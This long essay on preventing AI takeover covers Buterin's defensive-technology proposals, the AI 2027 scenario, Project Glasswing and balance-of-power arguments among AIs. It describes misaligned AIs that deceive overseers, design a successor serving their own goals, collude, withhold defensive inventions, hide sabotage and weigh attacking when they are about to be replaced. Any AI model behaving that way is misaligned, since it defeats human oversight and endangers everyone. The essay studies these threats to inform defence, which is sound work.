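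### One project or several

Since late 2024 people have argued about whether the West should merge its AI projects into one, a smaller version of the same question. Forethought mainly examines how a merger would affect racing, the security of the AI and the concentration of power.

Merging Western AI companies into a single project would remove competition between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit is smaller if governments could regulate the companies instead. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine one another's products and publish safety research to look responsible.

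Merging Western AI projects into one could increase or reduce the West's lead over China. Pooling computing power could extend the lead, which would give the merged project time to pause at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, trying harder to steal the American AI, or blockading Taiwan to cut off chips. Bureaucracy might also slow the merged project. Even with a bigger lead, pausing might be politically harder if the founders had justified the project as the way to beat China.

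The effect of merging projects on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would be a much more attractive target and might face serious attacks sooner. If thieves would get the AI either way, merging the projects would only let them steal everything from one place.

Forethought is more confident that merging would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any one company has now and fewer outsiders able to expose its misconduct. It would also work more closely with the White House, because a president with limited attention would have to divide it among several projects, leaving each more independent. The rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI, since competing companies have to offer better products sooner and to more people. The researchers'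 best guess is that merging is probably harmful on balance because of this concentration of power. They stress that they are very unsure, but they think anyone very confident that merging would be good is mistaken.

Their comparison covers only Western projects, so "several" means a handful of companies under one country's laws. Their conclusion therefore doesn't support letting anyone build superintelligence. But it suggests that pluralists can accept strict regulation of a few developers without accepting a merger, since regulation would bring some of a merger's benefits while leaving more than one centre of power.

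Supporters of an international project compare it with different alternatives: a project run by the American government alone, regulated private companies, and a project led by the United Nations. Its advantage over an American monopoly is that no single leader could easily take it over. Forethought also argues that starting with a private project may not keep power out of the government's hands. If a company came close to superintelligence, its government would probably step in and hastily set up its own project without any allies.

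Forethought's preferred model is Intelsat, an international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Members of an AGI project based on it would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or a scientific experiment. Intelsat also began under interim rules, like those Forethought proposes for an AI project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, because most proposals on this scale are too general to examine.

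The satellite comparison fails on the point that matters most for lock-in, which is whether members can refuse to renew the rules. Governments that disliked Intelsat's interim rules could refuse, because the organisation had no way to force them. A project with the world's only superintelligence might not need its members' consent when the renewal date came. To keep the power to refuse, members would need leverage over the project, such as control of its chip factories or separate AIs of comparable strength. That would bring back some of the rivalry the project was meant to end.

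### Whom people would trust

Buterin's evidence that people don't want a single controller is nine polls he ran on three platforms in 2023. In each poll, a majority preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a monopoly. He admits that each poll was small but thinks the uniform result makes up for it. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if opinion were evenly divided and the polls were independent, all nine would favour delay only once in 512 tries. But uniformity can't correct the bias in who answers Buterin's polls, and some people may have voted on more than one platform or on more than one version of the question.

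The choice was also limited to a monopoly or a delay, with no option for people who wanted several companies to continue under regulation or who wanted no restrictions at all. A survey that used a representative sample from many countries and included regulated competition as an answer would be much better evidence.

Buterin's result seems to conflict with the survey of 24 countries that Forethought cites, in which most people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military. But both results make sense if people object less to power held by someone they regard as their own. In his interview, Buterin suggested a way to test this. He said many people might accept their own government as a world dictator, but would feel differently about a major government picked at random, which might be American, Russian or Chinese. He thinks distrust between countries is behind much of geopolitics, including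 many of the bans on American technology abroad.

Legitimacy affects safety. A controller that people trust can rely on companies to report their work and on engineers to warn it about secret projects. Without that trust, it needs more surveillance and force to find these things out, which makes the fear of tyranny more reasonable. Trust might develop later, as it has for many states that began by conquest, or quickly after a disaster. But people frightened enough to accept a controller in a hurry are in a weak position to insist on limits to its power.

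Governments have mostly considered licences that would confine advanced AI to a few approved developers, and Buterin thinks these are unpopular because they look like monopolies. He asks whether people would prefer a ban on the most advanced research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, and a rule that developers must release less advanced models openly. Such a ban would treat everyone alike, which may be why a delay did so well in his polls. But the polls didn't specify who would enforce the delay, and stopping every company and army in the world for ten years takes considerable power, so the people who voted for it may have been voting for a controller too.

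## Making the world harder to take over

A ban on dangerous AI needs someone to enforce it, but better defences may not, because a hospital, city or country can strengthen its own without restricting anyone else. If the world's defences were good enough, one misaligned AI would not be enough to cause a disaster, and there would be much less need for a world controller.

### Easy defence and free government

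The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent it. A few soldiers behind a medieval stone wall could hold off a much larger army, until cannon made walls easy to break. The balance can differ between fields, and people can change it through what they invent and build.

Buterin thinks the balance also affects how people are governed. He argues in *d/acc* that decentralised, democratic and liberal societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it while the Nazis surrounded it. In his 2024 interview he added island powers such as Britain, which he thinks were more inclined to value trade, openness and freedom. He contrasted them with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer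 or be conquered. He wants technology to make the whole world easier to defend, as mountains do for Switzerland.

History gives this idea only partial support. Japan is a group of islands, yet for more than two centuries its shoguns kept out almost all foreigners and forbade their subjects to leave. Mongolia, whose open steppe is hard to defend, is now a democracy. Strong defences also protect tyrannies, which often end through defeat in war. To avoid this, Buterin needs defences that towns and individuals can use, not only states. The objection matters less for AI takeover, because an AI trying to rule the world would have to overcome well-defended tyrannies as well as democracies.

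In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin writes that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting wolves means finding and stopping everyone who might do something catastrophic before they act, which is how Bostrom would protect a vulnerable world. But when countries do this beyond their own borders, their neighbours see them as attackers and arm themselves. An AI that captured the cameras and drones used for this could also turn them on people, whereas it could do little with a captured protective device such as an air filter except switch it off.

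### What happens in *AI 2027*

In the story Buterin was answering, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any person. In autumn 2027 the company's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

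Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals, and manages a rapid build-up of robots and weapons. In 2029 it agrees with its Chinese counterpart, which is also misaligned, that a new AI called Consensus-1 will replace them both. People believe that Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. Its factories spread until people are in the way. In mid-2030 it releases engineered diseases that infect almost everyone before anybody notices, and drones kill most of the survivors.

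This is the fatal ending, in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, has since said they didn't expect events to move quite so fast.

Buterin did not dispute the dates, although he expects slower progress. He objected that only the leading AI seems to advance in the story. He found it inconsistent that AIs have cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet people are as easy to kill as they were in 2025. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

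### Disease

Buterin proposes defending against engineered disease by making it hard for pathogens to spread through the air and by detecting new infections early. Buildings could have better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs. Sensors could alert people to an infection within hours. Other instruments could watch for unknown viruses, which PCR tests can't do because they only detect the genetic sequences they were designed to find. Doctors could also strengthen people's immune systems against many diseases at once.

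He estimates that together these measures would cut transmission about 10- to 20-fold. He gives the example of a 4-fold cut from better air, a 3-fold cut from infected people quickly learning that they should stay at home, and a 1.5-fold cut from stronger immunity in the nose and lungs, which multiply to an 18-fold cut. He writes that this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

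An outbreak shrinks only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Each case of measles infects about 12 to 18 others among people with no immunity, so Buterin's claim is true near the top of his range but not at the bottom.

| Cut in transmission | New cases per case, if measles starts at 12 | New cases per case, if measles starts at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18-fold | 0.67 | 1.0 |
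| 20-fold | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 18-fold, but only where nine-tenths of infections happen | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The last row assumes that a tenth of infections happen in places with none of these defences. That tenth alone is enough to keep measles spreading. The three measures may also be less independent than the multiplication implies, since a sick person who stays at home still shares the air with their family.

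Measles is unusually hard to stop. Each case of the original strain of COVID-19 infected two or three people, and even the incomplete defences in the last row would have stopped it. The defences can also work without everyone's cooperation. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that, according to simulations, would have been five times worse than COVID-19 if it had struck twenty years earlier. Filters and ventilation already slow it down, and it dies out after about 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. These defences don't guarantee safety, because an AI designing a disease would try to make it harder to stop than measles. Buterin accepts that such an attack would still be extremely dangerous. He also admits that these defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones, which the scenario expects by 2029.

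### Hacking and persuasion

Buterin thinks defence will eventually win in cybersecurity, though many security experts think software will always have flaws and the best anyone can do is repair them quickly and threaten to retaliate. If only the attacker has an AI that is extremely good at finding flaws, the attacker will find plenty. But developers with a similar AI can run it before releasing a program and keep fixing the code until the AI finds no more flaws. They can also prove mathematically that the most important code behaves as it should, and isolate programs so that an intruder in one can't reach the others.

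He expects flaws to remain in software where it's hard to work out what people really want the program to do, and in software where security matters so little that companies would rather add features. He doesn't think either description fits the systems that keep people alive.

Part of his evidence is a trend towards fewer bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code. He got the figures from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, which is thin support for such an important claim. *AI 2027* also imagines 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking 2,400 times faster than people, and he argues that if they couldn't write secure code together, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario supposes. This is a good reason to think that secure code would be possible in such a world, but not that people would have it before the AI attacked.

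To counter persuasion, Buterin wants people to get their information from many places instead of a few large platforms. He also wants each person to have a loyal AI that runs on their own device and warns them when someone is trying to manipulate them. A Taiwanese app already checks messages on people's phones in this way. Most people won't adopt such tools quickly, so he would settle at first for protecting the politicians, officials and programmers whose decisions matter most.

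That would help against scams and faked videos, but Agent-5 doesn't need either. It wins people's trust mainly by lobbying well and giving better advice than anyone else can. An AI that checked Agent-5's statements for errors would find very few. To be useful, the checker would have to notice that Agent-5 kept playing down the arguments for limiting its power, which would require understanding politics nearly as well as Agent-5 does.

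### Three conditions

Buterin says that three conditions have to hold if his defences are to save more than a small community of hobbyists:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack everyone else's defences and disable them immediately.
- The leading AI doesn't control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

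He thinks the first could go either way. Governments might get lazy and all depend on one contractor, such as the data company Palantir, or they might choose a mix of local and open-source technology.

In *AI 2027*, the first and third conditions fail long before the attack. By 2030 Consensus-1 runs both countries' weapons and has captured most governments and media. The scenario puts humanity's last plausible chance of keeping control at the end of 2027, two and a half years before anyone falls ill. Filters installed in 2029 might save many lives in 2030, but they wouldn't restore human control of the military. Buterin's defences therefore have to be working, and under independent control, before governments trust an AI with their weapons and factories.

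### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo answered Buterin point by point in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. He agreed that it is better to armour sheep than to hunt wolves when people have the choice, but said that sometimes they don't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thought superintelligence was similar. The world might survive some misaligned AIs if they were weak, but the most powerful ones had to be aligned.

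The comparison with murder also supports Buterin. Police usually catch a murderer after the murder, and this keeps other people safe because one murderer can't kill a whole town before being caught. If one AI could kill everybody, someone would have to catch it before it attacked, which would take far more surveillance than ordinary policing. Defences that slowed the attack or confined it to one place would let people catch offenders afterwards instead.

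Buterin's argument also depends on someone trustworthy having an AI almost as good as the leader's. Abram Demski, who had objected that a superintelligence could use methods people had not prepared for, pointed out that in this scenario all the best AIs are on the same side and would design the vaccines, sensors and secure software. They could fail to produce any invention that would stop their takeover, or produce a bad version. Kokotajlo added that people in this ending never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nobody could build the loyal personal AIs that Buterin wants.

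The researcher Tom Davidson replied that an AI can't withhold inventions without risking discovery. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts write their own list separately. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson doubted that a company would do all this, and wasn't sure how much it would help.

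Kokotajlo thought the AI could avoid suspicion by working hard and visibly on all the defences that didn't threaten its plans. He compared this to the way the public treats OpenAI. A company that really wanted to prevent a dangerous concentration of power would be designing better ways to govern itself and lobbying to make them compulsory. OpenAI isn't doing this, but that doesn't convince people it is evil, because they disagree about what it should be doing. In the same way, some of OpenBrain's staff might become suspicious of the AI, but they couldn't persuade the rest.

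Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought a company had much more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. If everyone at OpenBrain wanted these defences, their influence on the AI would be more like that of the government and most of society pressuring OpenAI together, which would probably have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining a company whose leaders already trusted the AI and worried more about competitors, terrorists and China.

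Davidson's test is therefore most useful to people who are already suspicious, and it works only for ideas that human experts can have by themselves. It wouldn't reveal a subtle fault in a design that no expert fully understands. But several of Buterin's defences don't need a superintelligent designer, because engineers already know how to filter air and isolate computers from one another. If they install these defences before AIs can do the work better, no AI will have had the chance to sabotage them.

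### Surviving the first attack

Kokotajlo agreed that good preparation could prevent a sudden and total victory, but thought that the AI would probably win anyway. Even if France had secure computers and a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from the United States and China, the world's two largest economies. He could easily imagine a messy war instead of the scenario's quick massacre, but he expected humanity to lose it.

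Buterin argues that if an attack would probably fail at least in part, an AI that already held a powerful position would have a strong reason not to try. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war.

How well defences deter an AI depends on what it expects to happen if it doesn't attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complete control is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attack is worth 0, and it expects 0.6 if it carries on peacefully. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. Now suppose its makers are about to replace it, so carrying on is worth only 0.05. It will then attack if it thinks its chance is above 5%. Partial defences may deter an AI that is doing well, but they will do much less to deter one that is about to be replaced.

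An AI whose position is improving can also wait before trying to take over. In the scenario, Consensus-1 holds back for a long time to be sure of winning, since it gets stronger every month. Better defences might make it wait even longer. The delay would help people if they used it to discover that the AI was misaligned or to build up forces it didn't control, but not if they used it to give the AI more factories.

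Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of about five pages, showing which defences people build, who builds them and how the misaligned AIs then fail to take over. He predicted that timing would be a problem for the scenario, because nobody could build the loyal AIs until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be working against whoever tried. He agreed with Buterin that a slower timeline would leave more room for defence.

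### Before or after the harm

Yudkowsky, who had not read Buterin's essay, joined the discussion to make a general objection to relying on defensive AI. Some people have lost touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots. He asked why, if defensive AI reliably stayed ahead of harmful AI, nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk these people out of their delusions. He also noted that people often don't act even after a disaster, and that COVID-19 had not led governments to stop laboratories from making viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defences against the next pandemic.

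In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to put a defence in place before any harm occurred. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, not to the public, so that they could repair their programs before attackers had anything similar. This scheme, Project Glasswing, tested Buterin's prediction about what happens when defenders have a very good AI for finding flaws.

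The organisations discovered more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. By October the total had reached at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

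It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how to use it to break in. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not tell how much better it was at finding them. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so they were probably also searching much harder.

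The clearest leap was in exploiting flaws, an ability that is more useful for attack than for defense. Defenders can also use it to confirm that a flaw is real and decide which to repair first. Only Anthropic's decision to restrict the model kept this ability from attackers.

Epoch AI's review also gives some support to Buterin's prediction. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is roughly what Buterin's prediction implies for a program that people have searched thoroughly for flaws, although a stronger model might still find some that these tools missed.

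### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A software flaw remains dangerous until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. By late May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes in its count. But it also admitted that maintainers, who are often volunteers, had more reports than they could handle, and that some had asked it to slow down.

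Six months later the backlog was much larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security company, counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported, of which Anthropic had recorded 217 as fixed. Since September it had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. More than 1,600 findings were duplicates, and curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their program. The true number of repairs may be higher, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it, but it would have to be many times higher to make the backlog substantially smaller.

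Large companies did much better. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared American technology companies that had early access with Chinese and Russian companies that did not. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

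The share of flaws that were exploited fell because the companies disclosed many more unexploited flaws, while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. It was reasonable to fear that the extra disclosures would help attackers, and Mosk's result is good evidence that they didn't. But it doesn't show that attackers did less damage than before.

A shortage of people to do the repairs would explain both sets of results. A large company can pay its own engineers to fix its code, but a volunteer with a full-time job can't suddenly deal with a hundred reports. AI may remove this shortage as well, since many of Anthropic's partners already use Mythos Preview to write the repairs. Buterin suggested another remedy in 2025, making the owners of computers and other equipment legally liable if an AI takes them over and uses them to cause a catastrophe. This would give hospitals and power companies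 a reason to pay for the upkeep of the free software they depend on.

Glasswing tested defences against human attackers who did not have the best AI. In a takeover, the attacker would have the best AI, and might even be the AI that had checked everyone's code. A misaligned Mythos could have left a few flaws out of its reports, just as Demski feared that misaligned AIs would leave gaps in their inventions. The curl case suggests that having several AIs from different makers examine the same program could catch such omissions. If one AI left out a flaw, another would probably report it, unless the AIs were cooperating or were trained so similarly that they missed the same things.

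### Did early access need a gatekeeper?

Defenders had a head start because one company controlled the model and decided who could use it. On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It worked on the plan with the American government and others, and chose organisations whose software was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic. These criteria are sensible, but the organisations Anthropic left out had to hope their software would be safe without early access.

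Ten days later, the American government overruled Anthropic on who could use its models. Anthropic had by then released two newer ones, Mythos 5 and a more restricted version for the public, Fable 5. On 12 June the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method revealed only minor flaws that other companies' models could also find.

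The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then restored worldwide access the following week. Anthropic's older models had kept working throughout, so the interruption probably did little harm. But a hospital in another country that depended on the new models would have lost them overnight because of a decision by a government it had no say in. Buterin wants to avoid this kind of dependence.

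So Glasswing needed a gatekeeper, but nothing like a world government. Anthropic couldn't stop anyone else from building a similar model, and it expected many companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI may already have been a second gatekeeper. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Anthropic's model at finding flaws and writing exploits.

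Having several gatekeepers makes it less likely that any one of them can cut a defender off, although the American government could have given OpenAI the same order. Having several also helps attackers, because if two companies have equally dangerous models, an attacker needs access to only one of them. Everyone's safety then depends on the less careful company. A longer head start would give defenders more time for repairs, but it would also leave one company able to break into other people's systems for longer and give it more power over who was safe.

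The benefits also reached people without access. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in China and Russia. But firms there still have to find the flaws in their own programs without the best tools, and Mosk concludes that the restricted release made software security more unequal between countries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic widened access again in October by merging Glasswing with a programme for security professionals and creating three levels of access.

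### Clean air

Air filters and ventilation are of almost no use to an attacker, so no one needs to restrict access to them, and any school can install them without asking an AI company. They spread slowly because someone has to buy, fit and maintain equipment in every building, whereas a software company can send a repair to a billion computers at almost no cost.

Buterin complained in 2024 that people had been so eager to forget the pandemic that they were neglecting basic defences. He thought many of these defences would require no authoritarianism and at most $5 billion of public money. By January 2025 he saw progress on open-source vaccines and more interest in healthy indoor air, but governments still seem unprepared. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts had to respond to a pandemic that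 began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The exercises revealed gaps in what the United States could do and problems with its institutions. They involved only one virus, whereas Consensus-1 deliberately releases a dozen diseases.

Yudkowsky's objection is more convincing for disease than for software. A software company loses customers if attackers break into its products, so it has a good reason to act early. A landlord who cleans the air in an office pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to the people who work there and everyone they would have infected. Building codes solved much the same problem for fire safety, and a city can use them to require clean air without waiting for the rest of the world to agree.

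## Keeping many AIs in balance

Clean air and secure software would protect people from any AI that attacked them. Another way to prevent a takeover is to keep any one AI from becoming much stronger than the rest. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin calls this polytheistic AI and describes it as the main approach of people who oppose a single global AI organisation. Many people and companies would develop AIs and deliberately keep them similar in strength, hoping that a balance of power would last even after the AIs became superintelligent.

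### How a balance would stop a takeover

Suppose one of five equally strong AIs tries to take over the world. If the other four resist together, they outmatch it four to one. An AI that expects this has a good reason not to attack, even if it is misaligned. People wouldn't have to outthink it, because other AIs of similar intelligence would do so for them.

Equally strong AIs can protect people from an attacker among them only if some of the others side with people and have time to respond. An AI that could kill everyone by releasing one engineered disease wouldn't have to be stronger than its rivals. A balance of power therefore works much better in a world that is already fairly easy to defend.

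Open-weight release might not create such a balance, though people often assume it would. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run or alter the model. Publishing them helps weaker developers catch up, but a company could publish one model and keep a much stronger one for itself. The owner of a million chips can also run far more copies of a free model than the owner of ten. And a few companies could balance one another without publishing any weights.

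Market competition doesn't guarantee a balance either, since every company is trying to get ahead and one of them may succeed. Buterin's own programme, d/acc, is about which technologies people build, such as air filters. An air filter works just as well when one AI is far ahead, so someone can support d/acc and still doubt that a balance among AIs would last.

### When a lead grows

Developers who start out nearly equal may not stay that way. Buterin explained in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away.

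Suppose one AI has a strength of 1.1 and another a strength of 1.0, and both double every year. After ten years they have reached about 1,126 and 1,024, and the leader is still 10% ahead. Now suppose instead that stronger AIs are better at improving themselves, so that an AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its strength. An AI that starts at strength x₀ then has strength x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t) at time t, measured in arbitrary units.

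| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The race looks close for most of this period, but then the initial 10% lead grows until the leader is eleven times as strong as the follower. With four followers, the leader would become as strong as all of them combined at about t = 0.88. The formula can't hold forever, because it makes the leader infinitely strong soon after t = 0.9. Shortages of chips, electricity or good ideas would slow growth before then, and the final gap between the AIs would depend on when that happened.

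The follower never falls further behind in time. It reaches a strength of 110 about 0.09 units of time after the leader does, the same time it took to reach the leader's starting strength of 1.1. Two companies can therefore stay three months apart while the leader's advantage in strength grows much larger.

Nick Bostrom gave a similar account in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his account, the speed at which an AI improves equals the effort and skill that go into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If the AI does most of the work and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, growth can follow the formula in the table. If the difficulty rises quickly enough, growth slows and followers can catch up.

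Bostrom called the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". If it took hours or days, he expected one project to finish before any other had begun, since rivals are rarely that close together. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff lasting months or years could have either outcome.

Buterin's worst case was a sudden leap, in which a developer might discover nanotechnology, or a trick that makes its computers a hundred times as useful, and use it to find all the other possible improvements before anyone else. He doubted that competitors in such an unpredictable field would behave like "a bunch of horses that roughly stay within sight of each other".

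All of this assumes that developers improve their AIs separately, but they also copy one another. They hire each other's staff, read published research and train their models on the answers of better models (distillation). Copying helps followers catch up and could keep a race close even if growth were faster than exponential. It is harder when the leader keeps its best model and methods secret, and a company that believed it was near a decisive lead would have strong reason to do that.

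### What Ethereum taught Buterin

Buterin finds the idea of polytheistic AI interesting but worries that it is "an inherently unstable equilibrium", partly because he has spent years trying to maintain a similar balance in Ethereum. The computers that run Ethereum each use one of several programs, called clients, written by separate teams. If most of them used the same client, one mistake in it could disrupt the whole network. A client called Prysm once had more than 70% of the network. Ethereum's community deliberately worked to reduce that share, and it fell below 45%.

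He stresses that the market did not do this automatically. The Ethereum community is attempting what he calls an old libertarian dream, in which social pressure restrains monopolies instead of government. It has applied the same pressure to large staking pools, which gain influence over the network by combining many people's deposits, and has tried to spread the network's computers around the world.

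Keeping AIs in balance would be much harder. Ethereum's clients all do the same job, so an operator loses little by leaving the most popular one, but a company that switched from the best AI to the third best might lose customers to a competitor that didn't. An AI might also use its advantage to improve itself, whereas Prysm's popularity didn't make the program any better at writing its own next version. Buterin thinks the strongest AI could pull ahead very quickly this way, and that nothing could restore the balance once AIs became stronger than people.

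He also points out that many ordinary markets are natural monopolies, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. AI has some of the same economics, because a developer pays to train a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers. Email became concentrated for a different reason. In principle anyone can run an email service, but Buterin notes that the need to block spam has left a few large providers dominant and made it very hard to start a new one. This example is awkward for pluralists because the concentration came from people defending themselves against spam.

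Governments could do more than social pressure can. A competition authority could break up a company that got too far ahead, or make it share its technology. But a government that fears a foreign rival will be reluctant to weaken its own best developer, and no competition authority covers both the United States and China.

### Can defenders copy the attacker?

Paul Christiano stated the hope behind a balance of power more precisely in a 2019 post, *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

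Suppose misaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AIs control the other 99%. Christiano assumes that whatever the misaligned AIs could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much. If the misaligned AIs can get rich by mining asteroids, so can people. If the assumption always holds, people can expect to keep roughly 99% of the influence and decide later what to do with it.

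Christiano treated this as a useful approximation and listed many ways it might fail. One is that alignment is difficult. If an aligned AI is slower or less capable than a misaligned one, people who copy the misaligned AI's strategy will carry it out less well. A small handicap would take a long time to matter. If the misaligned AIs' resources grew by 12% a year and everyone else's by 10%, the misaligned AIs would need about 255 years to grow from their 1% share to half of the total. If the rates were 100% and 50%, they would need only 16 years.

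People also need air, food and a tolerable climate, and an AI that needs none of these could exploit that weakness. It could threaten to poison the atmosphere, and the same threat from people wouldn't work against it. It could also gain from a war that left the Earth uninhabitable, while people would lose everything they were trying to protect, even if they fought equally well.

People might refuse to copy an AI's strategy even when they could. An AI might lie to voters, build weapons in secret or cover a continent with factories, and people would have good moral and legal reasons not to do the same. People also disagree about what they want, so they may use much of their power against one another. Defenders can't copy a sudden attack after it has succeeded, so their AIs have to think of it first and prepare.

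The assumption also preserves only the share of power that each side starts with. That is reassuring if people start with nearly all the world's power, but if every leading AI is misaligned, it implies that people will keep very little. Ten misaligned AIs might hold one another in check, but none would hold power on people's behalf. So polytheistic AI faces the same objection that Daniel Kokotajlo made to Buterin's defences, which is that nobody in *AI 2027*'s fatal ending knows how to make an AI loyal.

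### How long a lead is too long?

Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagree about how large a lead would upset a balance. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead could be decisive. Davidson thinks the world could survive one, because the leader would still have to build things in the physical world, which is slow.

The advantage of a six-month lead depends on how quickly the relevant kind of power doubles. The table assumes that the follower goes through the same exponential growth six months later.

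| Time to double | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Once AIs do the research, AI software might double in ability every month, while factories, power stations and robots might double only every year. A six-month lead would then give the leader far better AI but only 1.4 times as much industry as it would have had without the lead. If winning a war takes a much larger army, the follower would have time to develop its own superintelligence before the leader could build that army.

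The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a much cleverer AI could win with the industry that already exists. It might do so by taking control of its opponents' weapons through hacking, or by advising governments so well that they hand over their armies, as they do in *AI 2027*. Both methods become harder if computers are secure and governments keep some of their forces away from AI, so the defences Buterin wants would also let the world survive a longer lead by one AI.

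If Davidson is right that factories take a long time to build, that makes it hard to conquer the world. It does much less to prevent someone from devastating it, because a laboratory that makes engineered diseases is far smaller than an arms industry.

### Four years or eight

Because a lead in time is worth more when growth is faster, pluralists have a reason to want slower progress even if it doesn't change who is ahead. Buterin argued for this in a debate with Guillaume Verdon, who founded the company Extropic and represents effective accelerationism online under the name Beff Jezos. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) first aired on 25 March, and the investment firm behind the podcast posted it again on 9 April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*

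Verdon wanted progress to move as quickly as possible, while Buterin wanted to accelerate more carefully so that power would not become concentrated and people would not lose control. According to Coinlive, Buterin said he did not oppose AGI but thought it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He also argued that more computing power can't speed up the kinds of progress that involve people and respect their circumstances. He complained of an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" in American society, in which some people create advanced technologies while others in the same city are homeless.

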